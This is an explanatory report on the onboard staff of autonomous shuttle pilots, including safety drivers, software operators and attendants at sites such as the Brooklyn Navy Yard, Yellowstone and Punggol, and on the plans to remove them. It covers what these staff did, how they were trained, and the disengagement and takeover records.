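# Safety Drivers and Software Operators in Autonomous Shuttle Pilots, and the Move to Running Without Onboard Staff

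## What are low-speed shuttle pilots on private sites, and who rides in them?

A low-speed autonomous shuttle is a small electric vehicle that carries a few passengers along a short, fixed route while a computer steers, brakes and accelerates. From the mid-2010s, several companies in Europe and the United States ran such shuttles as pilots, meaning trial services with few vehicles and a limited term. They often chose private sites, such as industrial parks, campuses, retirement communities and airport aprons, where one owner controls access and sets the traffic rules. The early shuttles usually carried passengers and one or two employees, who watched the system and could stop the shuttle or drive it themselves. The companies planned to run the shuttles without these employees later.

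One such pilot opened on 7 August 2019 at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, a 300-acre industrial park in New York City with more than 400 manufacturing businesses and about 10,000 workers. Optimus Ride, a Boston company that grew out of MIT in 2015, ran six electric vehicles there between the ferry stop at Dock 72 and the Cumberland Gate on Flushing Avenue. In its launch release, Optimus Ride (2019) promised a continuous weekday loop from 7 a.m. to 10:30 p.m., a weekend route from the dock to Building 77, and about 500 passengers a day. Rides were free. According to Tech Brew's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit NYC Streets*, the company had a two-year contract with the Yard, and each vehicle was a six-seat Polaris with eight cameras and three lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser pulses.

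Staff took two of the shuttle's six seats. On a ride-along for City & State's *Strapping into Brooklyn's new self-driving shuttles* (2019), the shuttle kept to between 10 and 15 mph while one employee, the safety driver, held their hands over the wheel and another, the software operator, watched sensor data on a laptop. Reporters at the launch used other names for these roles. City & State called both employees safety drivers, amNewYork called them "safety operators", and Futurism's *We Took a Ride on NYC's First Self-Driving Shuttle* called them engineers.

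City & State gave 1.1 miles as the distance from the gate to the dock, while Tech Brew gave it as the length of the whole loop. Tech Brew's version fits better with the eight-minute round trip reported in Brooklyn Eagle's *Self-driving cars make bumpy debut at Navy Yard* (2019), since covering 2.2 miles in that time would require averaging 16.5 mph, and amNewYork reported that the Yard's speed limit was 15. The number of riders is less clear. In an undated post from some time after the opening, NVIDIA, which supplied the computers and had invested in the company, put the total at more than 2,000 passengers, or four days' worth at the forecast rate.

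### The basic terms, with examples from the loop

The *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated limits. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines that task as everything a driver does in real time, such as steering, controlling speed and watching the surroundings, but not choosing the destination or scheduling trips. On the Navy Yard loop, the company had fixed the stops in advance and the system drove between them. During Tech Brew's ride, it steered past loading trucks, turned left across traffic without a signal to protect it, and crept forward at a stop sign to see round a corner.

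Those stated limits make up the *operational design domain*: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. At the Navy Yard, the domain was internal roads at no more than 15 mph. Optimus Ride had mapped these roads down to the lane markers and garbage cans, its chief executive Ryan Chin told amNewYork. The system could not make a three-point turn, so at the ferry stop, where the vehicles had to turn round in a tight space, an employee made the turn by hand while a colleague on the pavement directed him. Stephanie Wu, the company's head of product, told Futurism that there was "no fundamental reason" for this limitation. Optimus Ride's *Q3 Report 2019* (2019) to the City of Boston listed automated three-point turns among the features still in development. The weather limits are less clear, because the launch release gives opening hours that imply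 driving after dark but no limits for rain or snow.

Optimus Ride described its vehicles as *Level 4*. The scale comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. At Level 4, the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD) and copes by itself when something goes wrong. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme under SAE, defines Level 4 vehicles in its guide to describing ODDs as "requiring no human intervention to operate within their ODD".

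A Level 4 shuttle can still have two people in front to intervene because an SAE level reflects the role that the designers intend for the system, regardless of how it performs in practice. A company can call a vehicle Level 4 while it is still finding out whether the vehicle can perform at that level. The joint ISO/SAE text has a separate term, *driverless operation*, for trips on which nobody aboard is a driver or stands ready to become one. By that definition the Navy Yard service was not driverless, although the word appears in the headline of a trade-press report, *Optimus Ride driverless shuttles launch in Brooklyn Navy Yard* (Crowe, 2019).

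A *takeover* happens when a person aboard ends automated driving and controls the vehicle. In Optimus Ride's cars, the safety driver could switch to manual control immediately by pressing the brake or throttle or turning the steering wheel. The turn at the ferry stop was an expected takeover. *Disengagement* is a broader term for any end of automated driving, including one that the system starts. Near the end of Tech Brew's ride, the shuttle disengaged in a situation it did not recognise, and the safety driver had to drive. Manual control also has risks. On the preview day, a shuttle reversed slowly into a private car behind it, and a spokesperson told the Brooklyn Eagle that the safety driver had been in control at the time.

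The last term is the *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state to which a vehicle brings itself when it cannot continue safely. SAE's wording, which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats, is a little broader because it also allows a human user to bring the vehicle to that state. At Level 4, the system is responsible for doing so. If a shuttle lost its front lidar sensors halfway between the dock and the gate, pulling over to the kerb and stopping with its hazard lights on would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether stopping dead in the lane, with a lorry behind, would also qualify.

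An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the state a particular system can reach from the state one should expect, given the road and the condition of the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best any driver could do, so it counts as a minimal risk condition. If the automated driving system has lost its sensors and cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may still be its best choice, but the system has failed. The essay argues that the definition of Level 4 is circular without this distinction, because any system that can stop at all would always reach its own minimal risk condition. When Tech Brew's shuttle disengaged at the Navy Yard, a person took the wheel, so the ride gave no evidence on whether the system could have brought itself to a safe stop, the ability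 that separates Level 4 from Level 3.

### What a private site changes, and what it leaves

Speed is the most obvious difference. At the Yard's 15 mph limit, the vehicles had little more than a third of the kinetic energy they would have had at their top speed of 25 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed. They also needed far less road to stop. Chin overstated the benefit when he told the Brooklyn Eagle that there would never be fatalities at such speeds. *Safe Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, which Optimus Ride produced for the Massachusetts authorities, claims only that speeds below 20 mph dramatically reduce deaths.

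A small site also lets developers see the same places repeatedly. Sertac Karaman, co-founder and president of Optimus Ride, explained in MIT News' *Optimus Ride’s autonomous system makes self-driving vehicles a reality* that a fleet driving 10,000 miles in one small community passes a given intersection hundreds of times, whereas a fleet driving the same distance across the country sees each place once. Repetition is a good way to learn a route's ordinary traffic. It helps less with events that are rare everywhere, since a thousand passes through an intersection may not include a single child running out from behind a truck.

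New York had allowed tests of autonomous vehicles since 2017, but it required companies to have approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and a police escort. City & State reported that Optimus Ride needed neither because the Navy Yard was privately operated. The site's manager also decided who could enter, though it wanted more visitors. David Ehrenberg, head of the corporation that manages the Yard for the city, told amNewYork that he hoped to create more "moments of porousness" between the industrial campus and its neighbours. The ferry stop at one end of the shuttle's loop was on a public line.

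So large trucks, private cars, cyclists and pedestrians still shared the roads, and amNewYork's reporter noticed the shuttle hesitating before left turns and stuttering at stop signs. Wu told Futurism that pedestrians at the Yard did not like to follow the rules, and that the company valued the site partly for this reason. SAE's definition of "on-road" likewise includes private campuses that permit public access. Shuttles on private roads also face rain, snow and low sun, as they would on public roads.

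Optimus Ride also began testing on public roads in Boston's Seaport district in the summer of 2017, and by the autumn of 2019 it had driven more than 4,000 miles there in automated mode. VentureBeat's *Optimus Ride's driverless shuttles will begin its first NYC service August 7* lists a late-2016 pilot at the Perkins School for the Blind, near Boston, a service at Union Point, a 1,550-acre development south of Boston, and tests at Paradise Valley Estates, an 80-acre retirement community in Fairfield, California. The company also had an agreement for Halley Rise, a mixed-use development in Reston, Virginia. Crowe dates the start of the Reston service to June 2019, but the company's own report on the third quarter of that year, which is the safer source, still listed Reston and Fairfield as future launches. Optimus Ride has since stopped operating in Massachusetts.

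### Vehicles with and without a driver's seat

Optimus Ride's Polaris shuttles at the Navy Yard were converted GEM e4 and e6 cars. Both models belong to a federal class of low-speed vehicles and come with a steering wheel, pedals and a driver's seat. The company added sensors and a computer but left the controls in place, so an employee could drive the shuttle like any other car, whether to avoid a pedestrian or to park at the end of the day.

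The French companies EasyMile, which makes the EZ10, and Navya designed their box-shaped shuttles from the start without a driver's seat. One attendant typically rides with the passengers and has a stop button and usually a handheld controller for driving the shuttle manually. In December 2016, the bus operator First Transit brought EasyMile shuttles to Bishop Ranch, a 585-acre office park in San Ramon, California. Each shuttle had room for 12 passengers and followed a pre-programmed route between designated stops. According to METRO Magazine's *First Transit to pilot autonomous vehicle passenger shuttle* (2016), each also carried one customer service agent to answer passengers' questions.

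The type of vehicle affects what the person aboard can do. In a converted car, a safety driver sits facing the road with hands and feet near the controls and can swerve, brake or accelerate within moments. An attendant in a pod can stop it quickly but has no steering wheel to swerve around a hazard. A pod therefore has less human backup than a converted car, even with an employee aboard.

### From two staff to none

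Companies across the industry usually plan to staff shuttles in three stages. Two employees ride in the vehicle while the system is new, and later only one does, either a safety driver or an attendant. In the third stage no employee is aboard, and staff in a remote operations centre watch several vehicles at once and help when one gets stuck. Pods such as those at Bishop Ranch started at the second stage. Optimus Ride's public statements left out the second stage. Chin told the Brooklyn Eagle in March 2019 that all deployments would "start initially with operators" and then move to remote operation.

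The staff time needed for each ride helps explain the wish to run shuttles without onboard employees. If all six Navy Yard shuttles ran the full weekday timetable with two employees each, they would use 186 hours of staff time a day. With the 500 daily riders the company expected, that is about 22 minutes of paid work per ride, on a loop that took eight minutes. If one person monitored all six shuttles from a desk, it would be less than two minutes per ride. MIT News reported that the founders hoped to monitor fleets with fewer people, much as air traffic controllers monitor planes.

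"Remote operation" can mean several things, and the company's statements did not make clear which it meant. In remote monitoring, a person elsewhere only watches the vehicle. In remote assistance, that person gives the vehicle information or permission while the system continues to drive. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time. Crowe reported that engineers in Boston would "remotely monitor" the shuttles once the staff had left them, which suggests a smaller role than Chin's phrase. In August 2026, AVSC (2026) published a voluntary best practice for training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants for Level 4 and 5 vehicles.

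At the Navy Yard, the software operator rode in the shuttle with the safety driver. Optimus Ride's release placed both employees "in the vehicle", and reporters who took rides saw them there. The Brooklyn Eagle alone listed "workers watching remotely" among the safety layers at launch. Some employees may well have followed the shuttles from elsewhere in those first weeks, but they did not replace anyone in the front seats, and Wu described remote supervision of the whole fleet as a future step. When Futurism's reporter asked the two engineers in his shuttle whether people would stay aboard to reassure passengers or because the system was not ready, they answered "technology". Three months after the opening, City & State still found two employees in each vehicle, according to an article reproduced in the New York State Bar Association's *Do self-driving vehicles have a future in New York?*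 (2019).

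## What do the safety driver and the software operator each do?

On 26 March 2018, sixteen months before the Brooklyn loop opened, the City of Boston (2018) updated its public summary of safety measures for autonomous vehicle tests on its streets. In it, Optimus Ride, one of the companies testing there, said it kept at least two people in each vehicle at all times. The safety driver sat behind the steering wheel, monitored the vehicle's course, the traffic and the surroundings, and could take control at any moment. The software operator watched a computer display showing what the vehicle had detected, its current state and its next action, and told the safety driver anything relevant to safety.

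Optimus Ride chose to have a software operator as well as a safety driver. In its list of city and state requirements, Boston asked for only one person, a trained safety driver secured in the driver's seat and able to take command. Optimus Ride kept both people, and by 2019 it called the software operator the "safety associate" and the safety driver the "test driver". In its *Application to Test ADS on Public Ways in Massachusetts* (2019), the company wrote only "Not applicable" under the heading "Testing Without Safety Associate".

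The company used two people because neither seat gave a full view. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb ahead of the shuttle. The safety driver can see her but cannot tell whether the system has detected her, and at 15 mph the shuttle travels 22 feet for every second the driver waits to find out. The software operator can see on the laptop whether the system has detected her and whether the planned path stops short of her. To know both things, one person would have to look down at a screen while the vehicle was moving. nuTonomy, another company testing in Boston, said it seated a test engineer beside each safety driver for this reason. The engineer continuously told the driver what the vehicle was going to do, so the driver never had to look away from the road.

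Optimus Ride told Boston that its staff were "layers of redundancy" for detecting obstacles. It counted the sensors as one layer, the safety driver as another, the software operator as a third and the engineers who studied the recordings as the last. This count overstates the redundancy. The software operator's display relied on the same sensors and software as the automated driving, so if the sensors missed an obstacle, the operator would notice it only by looking up from the laptop. The company also let only the safety driver take over, so a software operator who spotted a fault had to describe it to the driver, who then had to understand and act. The engineers' analysis could only make later rides safer.

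### One ride, step by step

A reporter for MIT Technology Review described an evening ride at Union Point, a development south of Boston where Optimus Ride ran a fleet of seven cars. A resident got in at the railway station and chose a route on a touch-screen tablet. The software operator authorised the trip on his laptop, and the safety driver pressed a button on the dashboard to start automated driving. According to Optimus Ride, a green light marked "autonomous" then came on, and a white light marked "manual" replaced it when a person was driving. The system worked only with a laptop connected to the car.

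While the vehicle was moving, the software operator told the driver what it had detected and what it was doing. The driver reported hazards outside and told the operator when the vehicle handled them clumsily. Both employees could compare the street with the software's map, which showed other vehicles in green and pedestrians in orange.

The same reporter rode through a Boston industrial park, where the car waited a long time at an intersection. Just as it was about to go, a man walked in front of it. The car moved forward about a foot and stopped by itself. A safety driver has to decide whether to brake while the car is covering that foot. A software operator can check whether the man appeared on the map before the car began to move. If he did, the fault probably lies in how the software planned around him. Otherwise, it lies in detection, and a different group of engineers may need to look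 at it.

The safety driver could take over by using the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, shifting into neutral, pulling the emergency brake or turning off the key. The company wanted drivers to be able to do this during any manoeuvre, and told them to do it if the vehicle was about to break a traffic law. Sometimes the system started the handover. If it could not find a safe path, it was supposed to stop the vehicle and leave the driving to the safety driver. For certain faults, it could instead release control or signal the driver to take over.

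Drivers also had to recognise when conditions were outside the operational design domain. In moderate rain in Boston, for instance, the company stopped automated service if the sensors gave false alarms too often, though staff could keep driving manually.

The vehicle recorded sensor data and whether the system or the driver was in control, while the software operator took notes for the engineers on anything unusual. The notes mattered because a recording can show that the driver pressed the brake but not why. The driver may have seen a child between two parked trucks, or may just have disliked how close the shuttle was to the kerb, and the engineers would need to respond differently to each.

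### Who got the jobs, and how the company trained and checked them

Optimus Ride told Boston that it judged candidates on their professional driving background, technical aptitude and professionalism. Its undated job advertisements had lower requirements. One, *Tester (Safety Driver/Software Operator)*, offered a part-time, short-term contract at Union Point to someone at least 21 years old who had held a licence for a year. Applicants had to pass a background check, have a good driving record and be comfortable running software on a laptop in a moving vehicle. Professional driving experience, a technical degree and familiarity with Linux were a bonus.

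*Vehicle Software Operator*, another Optimus Ride advertisement, listed the same duties, down to the phrase "safely operating vehicle". The company evidently wanted people who could fill either front seat. A software operator was therefore not necessarily a software engineer, although reporters at the Navy Yard called them that. In both advertisements, the company offered mentorship from its engineering team and asked for detailed feedback in return.

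Training took two weeks according to the 2018 statement and 80 hours according to the 2019 application, which are equal at 40 hours a week. Trainees first learned in a classroom about the parts of the system and how they connect. They then rode with experienced drivers, operated the vehicle inside the company's indoor test facility, and finally drove under supervision on public roads, where the instructors added emergency manoeuvres as the trainees improved. The assessment covered starting the system, engaging and disengaging it, logging problems and knowing its limits. Trainees who failed had to review the material and try again.

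The application is inconsistent about when staff were ready to handle a vehicle. The company wrote in one place that employees completed all their training first, and in another that it certified them after the first 40 hours. The second account is more detailed, so it is probably closer to what happened. Newly certified drivers spent the remaining 40 hours shadowing experienced colleagues and driving under supervision.

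In 2018 the company's lead test engineers ran the training. An advertisement titled *Deployment Operations Instructor* sought an instructor to teach each class of safety drivers and software operators for about 30 hours a week. Applicants needed teaching experience and a degree in any subject, but experience with self-driving vehicles was only a bonus. The instructor would also take shifts testing the vehicles to keep up with changes in the software.

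Optimus Ride checked on certified staff by watching dash-camera footage at random. Work below the training standard led to a verbal warning and retraining. Unsafe behaviour, which the company defined as carelessness that could have caused an accident "were it not for luck or swift action", also led to a written warning. Gross negligence or deliberate harm led to dismissal. The company limited consecutive hours at the wheel and restricted phone use, although it also advertised for people able to test vehicles "for extended hours".

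In a later account, Optimus Ride called everyone who operated a vehicle a "Vehicle Safety Operator" and also described scheduled audits, coaching and a way to report problems anonymously. A committee of senior engineering and operations staff investigated safety-critical reports and told employees what it found. All of this is the company's own description, written for the public authorities that supervised its tests. The company gave them no figures on how many audits it had done or how many people had failed one.

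### Three functions behind the job titles

The job titles at this company changed several times in a few years, and most contained the word "safety". They are a poor guide to what each person did, because staff aboard a shuttle perform three distinct functions.

Preventing a crash requires someone who watches the road continuously and can brake or steer at once. At Optimus Ride, this was the safety driver, whom the company "exclusively tasked" with operating the vehicle safely.

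Diagnosing the software means noticing that the system has behaved badly, working out roughly why, and giving engineers enough detail to fix it. Much of this can wait until the vehicle has stopped. Diagnosis also covers events that endangered nobody, such as the shuttle stopping too far from the kerb.

Looking after passengers includes greeting them, explaining the ride, making sure they wear seat belts and turning away anyone the rules exclude. According to the Optimus Ride application, 21,000 passengers had ridden at the Navy Yard by mid-October 2019. That is about 300 a day since the opening, and ten times the total NVIDIA gave. Many of them must have been riding in a self-driving vehicle for the first time.

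The software operator had a more varied job than the safety driver. The operator watched the system, took notes and had to keep the driver alert, and could also welcome passengers and answer their questions. These tasks competed for the operator's visual attention. If a passenger asked a question during a left turn across traffic, the operator could not look at the passenger and the planned path at the same time.

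Passengers could distract the safety driver too. On Futurism's ride, the driver entertained a reporter by raising his hands in the air as if on a roller coaster, which moved them away from the controls.

### How other services divided the work

In the autumn of 2018, researchers at Texas A&M University ran two electric trolleys on a two-block route in downtown Bryan, Texas, at no more than 7 to 10 mph. Two student workers rode in each trolley, one as safety driver and one as navigator. The navigator would have had little route-finding to do on so short a route. The company Designated Driver later announced a plan to replace the university's safety driver with remote driving, which would move the job of preventing crashes out of the vehicle. It said a safety navigator would stay aboard to support passengers and teach them about the technology.

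The Bryan team made disengagements one of its main measurements. In Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M launches autonomous shuttle project in downtown Bryan* (2018), project leader Srikanth Saripalli counted every time the safety driver took control as a disengagement, whether to slow the trolley by hand or to stop for a break at the end of a run. A break therefore counted as much as an emergency. Saripalli promised to publish the reasons along with the numbers, and an engineer diagnosing the software would need the reasons more than the total.

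The Mi-Link minibus in Oxfordshire, England, had a crew of two but no software operator. The bus company First Bus ran it in 2023, at first on a 12-minute circuit of Milton Park, a business park whose private roads carry about 14,000 vehicles a day. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed the trainer and all six "safety operators", bus drivers with four to 16 years' experience, for *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*. Two operators rode together and swapped seats every hour or two. One sat at the wheel as safety driver, while the other helped the driver and talked to passengers.

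Engineers from Fusion Processing, which built the driving system, did much of the diagnosing. They were often on the bus, especially in the first weeks. Drivers also filled in feedback forms. One driver found that pressing the on-screen icons for crossings and junctions in the wrong order could make the bus brake hard. He reported this to Fusion, which fixed it.

Training took less than two days, compared with Optimus Ride's two weeks. The six drivers tried the bus on an old airfield runway, spent a morning in a classroom, and then shared four hours on the route. They took no formal test, but each had to complete at least two laps at the wheel. Flower and colleagues caution that this may not be enough for people who are not already bus drivers. Their evidence comes from interviews with keen volunteers, and they did not measure how quickly or how well the drivers took over.

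The Mi-Link drivers were told "if in doubt, take back control". This instruction was suited to preventing crashes, but it made faults harder to diagnose. One driver noted that the bus had never hit the kerb in automated mode, then added that "maybe we didn't give it the chance", because the drivers always took over when it came close. On a later, longer route to the railway station, several drivers learned where the bus braked harshly and took control just before those places to avoid upsetting the passengers. Such takeovers have little to do with safety, and they keep the fault out of the driving record, so an engineer would learn of it only if the driver wrote it down.

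By then most of the six felt confident enough to supervise the bus without a colleague, and First Bus agreed to let them choose whether to work alone or in pairs. Their bus still had a steering wheel and pedals, unlike pods such as the Navya shuttle that ran on Texas A&M's main campus. That shuttle carried only one safety operator, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *What is the autonomous shuttle?*.

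The Ann Arbor Observer followed one such attendant, Robert Haas, through a morning on another Navya shuttle, which Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle test facility, ran on a one-mile route. Mcity called him a "safety conductor", and he performed all three functions himself. He carried a controller with two joysticks for steering and speed, and a red button that locked the brakes. He had orders to err on the side of caution, so when a car tried to overtake during a left turn, he pressed the button before the shuttle reacted. At stop signs he stopped and started the shuttle by hand, as the university required.

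Haas also monitored error messages and, after every shift, reported unexpected slowdowns and traffic problems. Once the shuttle slowed for a manhole cover. Another time he stopped it for a baby groundhog that was too low for the lasers to detect. He also made passengers wear seat belts, handed out survey cards and told a father that the rules did not allow children aboard. He kept watch alone, but he had some margin because the shuttle was moving at 12 mph and he had a button that stopped it "on a dime".

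On Treasure Island, a former naval base in San Francisco Bay, the operating company Beep also put one attendant with a handheld controller on each shuttle in 2023. During a test ride, the attendant steered around a utility truck blocking part of the road. Tilly Chang, head of the county's transportation authority, said in Transport Topics' *San Francisco Tests Out Driverless EV Shuttle* that having an attendant aboard "makes everyone feel comfortable". This reassurance is passenger care, which an attendant could provide without touching the controller. A trial that keeps attendants for this reason shows little about whether the shuttle still needs them for safety.

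### Safety operators in Punggol, 2026

One of the newer shuttle services with staff aboard runs on public roads in Punggol, a residential district of Singapore. Two transport companies, Grab and ComfortDelGro, operated 15 passenger vehicles there in early November 2026, according to CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses*. Their onboard employees, whom the companies call safety operators, sit at the wheel and do the safety driver's job.

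The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert* describes the working day of Sherman Seng, who works at ComfortDelGro. At about 8 a.m. the team checks and cleans the vehicles and holds a briefing. Seng then drives manually to the pick-up point, carries passengers from 9.30 a.m. and usually finishes at about 6.30 p.m. He gets up to stretch every two hours.

While the shuttle drives, Seng records its mistakes, such as abrupt braking, sharp turns, hazard lights left off at a stop, or hesitation in giving way to oncoming traffic. He and his colleagues report these to the engineers after the rides, and also try out new versions of the software on a test vehicle before the passenger vehicles get them. Optimus Ride assigned this diagnosing to a second person. Reporting a mistake can lead to quick action. In November, when a ComfortDelGro shuttle stopped inside a yellow box junction,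 the operator aboard promptly flagged it and the company began adjusting the software, according to Stomp's *CDG autonomous vehicle stops in yellow box in Punggol*.

Operators must take over if the system malfunctions or a situation becomes dangerous. Otherwise they are not supposed to touch the wheel or the brakes. Sarah Ahmad, who supervises safety operators at Grab, told The Straits Times that this took some getting used to. Deciding when to intervene is harder without a colleague to read out the planned path. On 17 January a safety officer took control when a ComfortDelGro vehicle changed lanes for no obvious reason, and the vehicle hit a road divider. The Straits Times' *Punggol self-driving vehicle’s collision due to human intervention* reported that a later simulation indicated the system would have completed the manoeuvre safely. The company and the transport authority then reviewed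 their guidance on when to intervene.

The operator also deals with passengers. Seng had to handle a family that insisted on bringing a small child aboard without a booster seat. Given these duties, operators understandably objected in CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) to the idea that they "sit there and do nothing".

Their training is longer than Optimus Ride's was. ComfortDelGro sends its operators to Guangzhou, China, for three weeks of practice. Ahmad trained at Grab for a month, which was more than 100 hours by her count (Koh, *Autonomous shuttle trials begin in Punggol*). She had to pass a theory test, study how the vehicle behaved on the road and drive it manually before she used the automated mode. She also had to learn to drive from the left side of the vehicle, since cars in Singapore normally have the wheel on the right.

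Ahmad has since qualified as a remote operator, which would allow her to manage several vehicles from an operations centre. So far, the centre has not replaced any onboard staff. When The Straits Times interviewed William Tan, ComfortDelGro's fleet manager, he was overseeing five vehicles from the company's control centre, along with 12 safety operators.

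## What have onboard staff caught, and what have they missed?

On the shuttle services with the best records, automated driving stopped or an employee took over several times a day. Most of these interruptions involved little danger. The shuttle had met a parked car or a patch of weeds, or had stopped and could not determine when to start again. An employee may have prevented a collision in only a few published cases. Collisions and injuries still happened with an employee aboard, some while the employee was driving.

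The fullest figures come from two pilots that the US National Park Service ran in 2021. *Automation in Our Parks* (Cregger, Mahavier and colleagues, 2022) evaluates both. At Yellowstone, two Olli shuttles linked a visitor area first with some lodges and later with a campground. At the Wright Brothers National Memorial in North Carolina, one EasyMile shuttle ran between the visitor centre and the monument. Each shuttle carried one attendant. Visitors' cars used the same roads, but the Park Service controlled those roads much as the owner of a private site would. At Yellowstone, the Park Service and its contractor added seven stop signs to slow other traffic.

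*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about what went wrong on a third service, in Detroit. For 13 weeks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a shuttle took older and disabled people between two residential communities and a medical centre. It ran five days a week on a half-hour route, at no more than 11 mph and only in dry weather. Pandemic rules limited it to one passenger at a time, plus an attendant. Four attendants shared the work, and the service carried about 1,500 passengers.

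The Detroit researchers mainly wanted to learn whether these passengers would accept the shuttle and could use it. The manufacturer refused to release its operating data, so the researchers relied on the attendants' observations of faults. They can therefore describe each kind of fault but not how common it was.

### Other people on the road

Optimus Ride gave the City of Boston two examples of takeovers from the third quarter of 2019. In one, a pedestrian looking at a phone stepped into the road right in front of the vehicle. Ruijie He, the company's vice president of engineering, braked. A New York Times reporter, in a passage that Optimus Ride reproduced, noted that the car was programmed to stop on its own but that Ruijie He "did not want to take any chances". In the other, a distracted driver in an oncoming car drifted into the vehicle's lane, and the safety driver took over and stopped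 until the car had passed.

He may have prevented a collision, or the car may have been about to brake anyway. In its third-quarter *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Progress Report* (2018), Optimus Ride wrote that its engineers could work out afterwards what a vehicle would have done without intervention, and whether it would have hit something. The company did not publish the result for either of the 2019 cases.

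Other takeovers had less to do with immediate danger. In its next quarterly report, Optimus Ride listed takeovers prompted by other drivers rolling through stop signs or making illegal U-turns. It also told the city that its safety drivers took over to keep pace when traffic was moving faster than the 20 mph limit, which probably meant they were breaking a limit the system had been obeying.

In Detroit, the shuttle stopped correctly at intersections but could not interpret the movements of cross traffic, so the attendant decided when it should restart. The Yellowstone shuttles also often needed an attendant to prompt them to restart when other traffic was present. In both cases, attendants were doing a part of the driving that the system could not yet do. A wrong decision could send the shuttle into the path of a car, so a shuttle without an attendant still needs a safe way to decide when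 to restart.

Stopping too readily can also be dangerous. During the first week at the Wright Brothers memorial, the shuttle stopped at a pedestrian crossing even when nobody was waiting. Drivers tried to overtake it there, which put people on the crossing at risk. Attendants could see this happening, but fixing it took changes to the service. The project team watched the site, changed what the attendants did at the crossing, and let cars pass while the shuttle was moving.

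The shuttles had the most trouble in busy parking areas. At the Wright Brothers memorial, the main parking area made up less than 9 per cent of the route but accounted for 23 per cent of the disengagements. On Yellowstone's campground route, 56 per cent of the disengagements that the evaluators could map happened in the parking area. A small private site may be mostly parking areas like these, so driving there may be difficult even at low speeds.

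### Obstructions, weeds and faded paint

Obstacle detection caused 90 per cent of the 478 disengagements that Beep, the operating company, recorded at Yellowstone. This category includes cars backing out of spaces as well as harmless branches. Staff there moved a dumpster because the shuttles kept braking as they passed it. At the Wright Brothers memorial, weeds within a foot and a half of the road made the shuttle slow, stop or disengage, so park staff mowed as often as every three days. Even small insects could disturb the sensors. An attendant can quickly see that an obstacle is only a weed and have the shuttle continue.

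Other obstacles did block the road, and the Detroit shuttle could not steer round them itself. It waited behind parked cars and roadworks unless the attendant drove it past them with the handheld controller. Attendants at the Wright Brothers memorial made 128 such detours. Sometimes a tour bus or trailer stuck out of a parking space too short for it, and the attendant asked the owner to move it if they were nearby.

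Driving around an obstacle has its own risks. In Detroit, a construction site wall blocked an attendant's view to the right, and another vehicle suddenly appeared as the attendant was trying to turn right. The vehicles did not collide, but Zhong and colleagues report that the attendant was scared.

In Detroit, neither the system nor the attendant stopped a shuttle from crushing a traffic cone that had fallen over in the road. The shuttle braked for the cone, then moved forward again, apparently because it had lost the cone in a blind spot. The same blind spot could hide something more important than a cone. The researchers do not explain why the attendant failed to stop the shuttle when it moved again.

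Takeovers attributed to faded lane markings are harder to classify. In its 2019 account, Optimus Ride blamed takeovers largely on environmental factors "such as unclear or faded lane markings". But it had told Boston in late 2018 that its vehicles already had crossings and lane layouts built in. It complained then that other drivers could not see the markings and did not understand why the vehicle was slowing. One quarter earlier, it had described drivers trying to overtake on the right, through a cycle lane with worn markings that its vehicles were staying out of. Other people's behaviour may therefore have caused some of the takeovers attributed to faded markings, but the company published too little detail to separate them.

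### Lost position and sudden braking

These shuttles follow a mapped path and must locate themselves to within a few centimetres. Satellite positioning alone is accurate only to a few metres, so a base station near the route sends corrections. At Yellowstone, a weak signal interrupted those corrections and caused 43 disengagements, or 9 per cent of the total. Each time, the attendant drove until the signal recovered. Departures from the path caused only 0.6 per cent of the disengagements, and attendants' errors caused 0.4 per cent.

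When the Detroit shuttle lost track of its position, it could brake hard without warning to avoid straying from the route. One passenger, who was standing to see the view and holding a support ring, lost balance in such a stop and suffered minor injuries. In cold weather, the laser sensors could also mistake steam from manholes for a solid object, and the shuttle sometimes braked and accelerated repeatedly until the attendant drove it clear.

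An attendant who is watching the road has little chance of preventing a stop like this, because nothing visible outside shows that it is coming. The best protection against this software fault is to make sure beforehand that everyone is sitting down with a seat belt fastened. A service could easily overlook this kind of passenger care if it counted only braking and steering as safety work.

Returning control to the system was also risky. After driving round an obstacle in Detroit, the attendant had to place the shuttle within three metres of its route and within 10 degrees of the right direction. If the positioning had failed and the attendant had not noticed, the shuttle could turn sharply or brake hard when it restarted. In the worst case, it swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the attendant off his seat. The positioning status was on a screen above his head, so he could not watch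 it and the road at the same time. In Optimus Ride's cars, the software operator could have read that status out.

With practice, the Detroit attendants learned to recognise the patterns behind the faults and took manual control before a problem developed. This made the ride safer but, as with the Mi-Link drivers, it also made the system's weaknesses harder to count. A new attendant, or a remote worker who had never ridden the route, would not have this knowledge unless somebody had written it down.

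### Weather, batteries and lost days

Staff sometimes dealt with a hazard by suspending service. At Yellowstone, rain interrupted service on six days, and worries about wind and hail interrupted it on one. At the Wright Brothers memorial, battery trouble caused eight suspensions and weather caused seven. The shuttle there could run in light or moderate rain, but sometimes with more disengagements and manual driving.

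Mcity required the conductors on its campus shuttles to stop service when the windscreen wipers had to run continuously. It set its weather limits so that conductors could always see the road well. A shuttle without a conductor would not need this limit for that reason, but rain can still disturb the sensors it depends on.

| | Yellowstone | Wright Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttles | 2 | 1 |
| Trips | 2,544 | 809 |
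| Passengers | 10,057 | 3,380 |
| Days of full service | 38 of 84 scheduled | 46 of 64 planned |
| Recorded disengagements | 478, with June missing | 620 |
| Disengagements per shuttle on a full day | about 7 | 10.6 |
| Planned hours of service a day | 9 | 5.5 |

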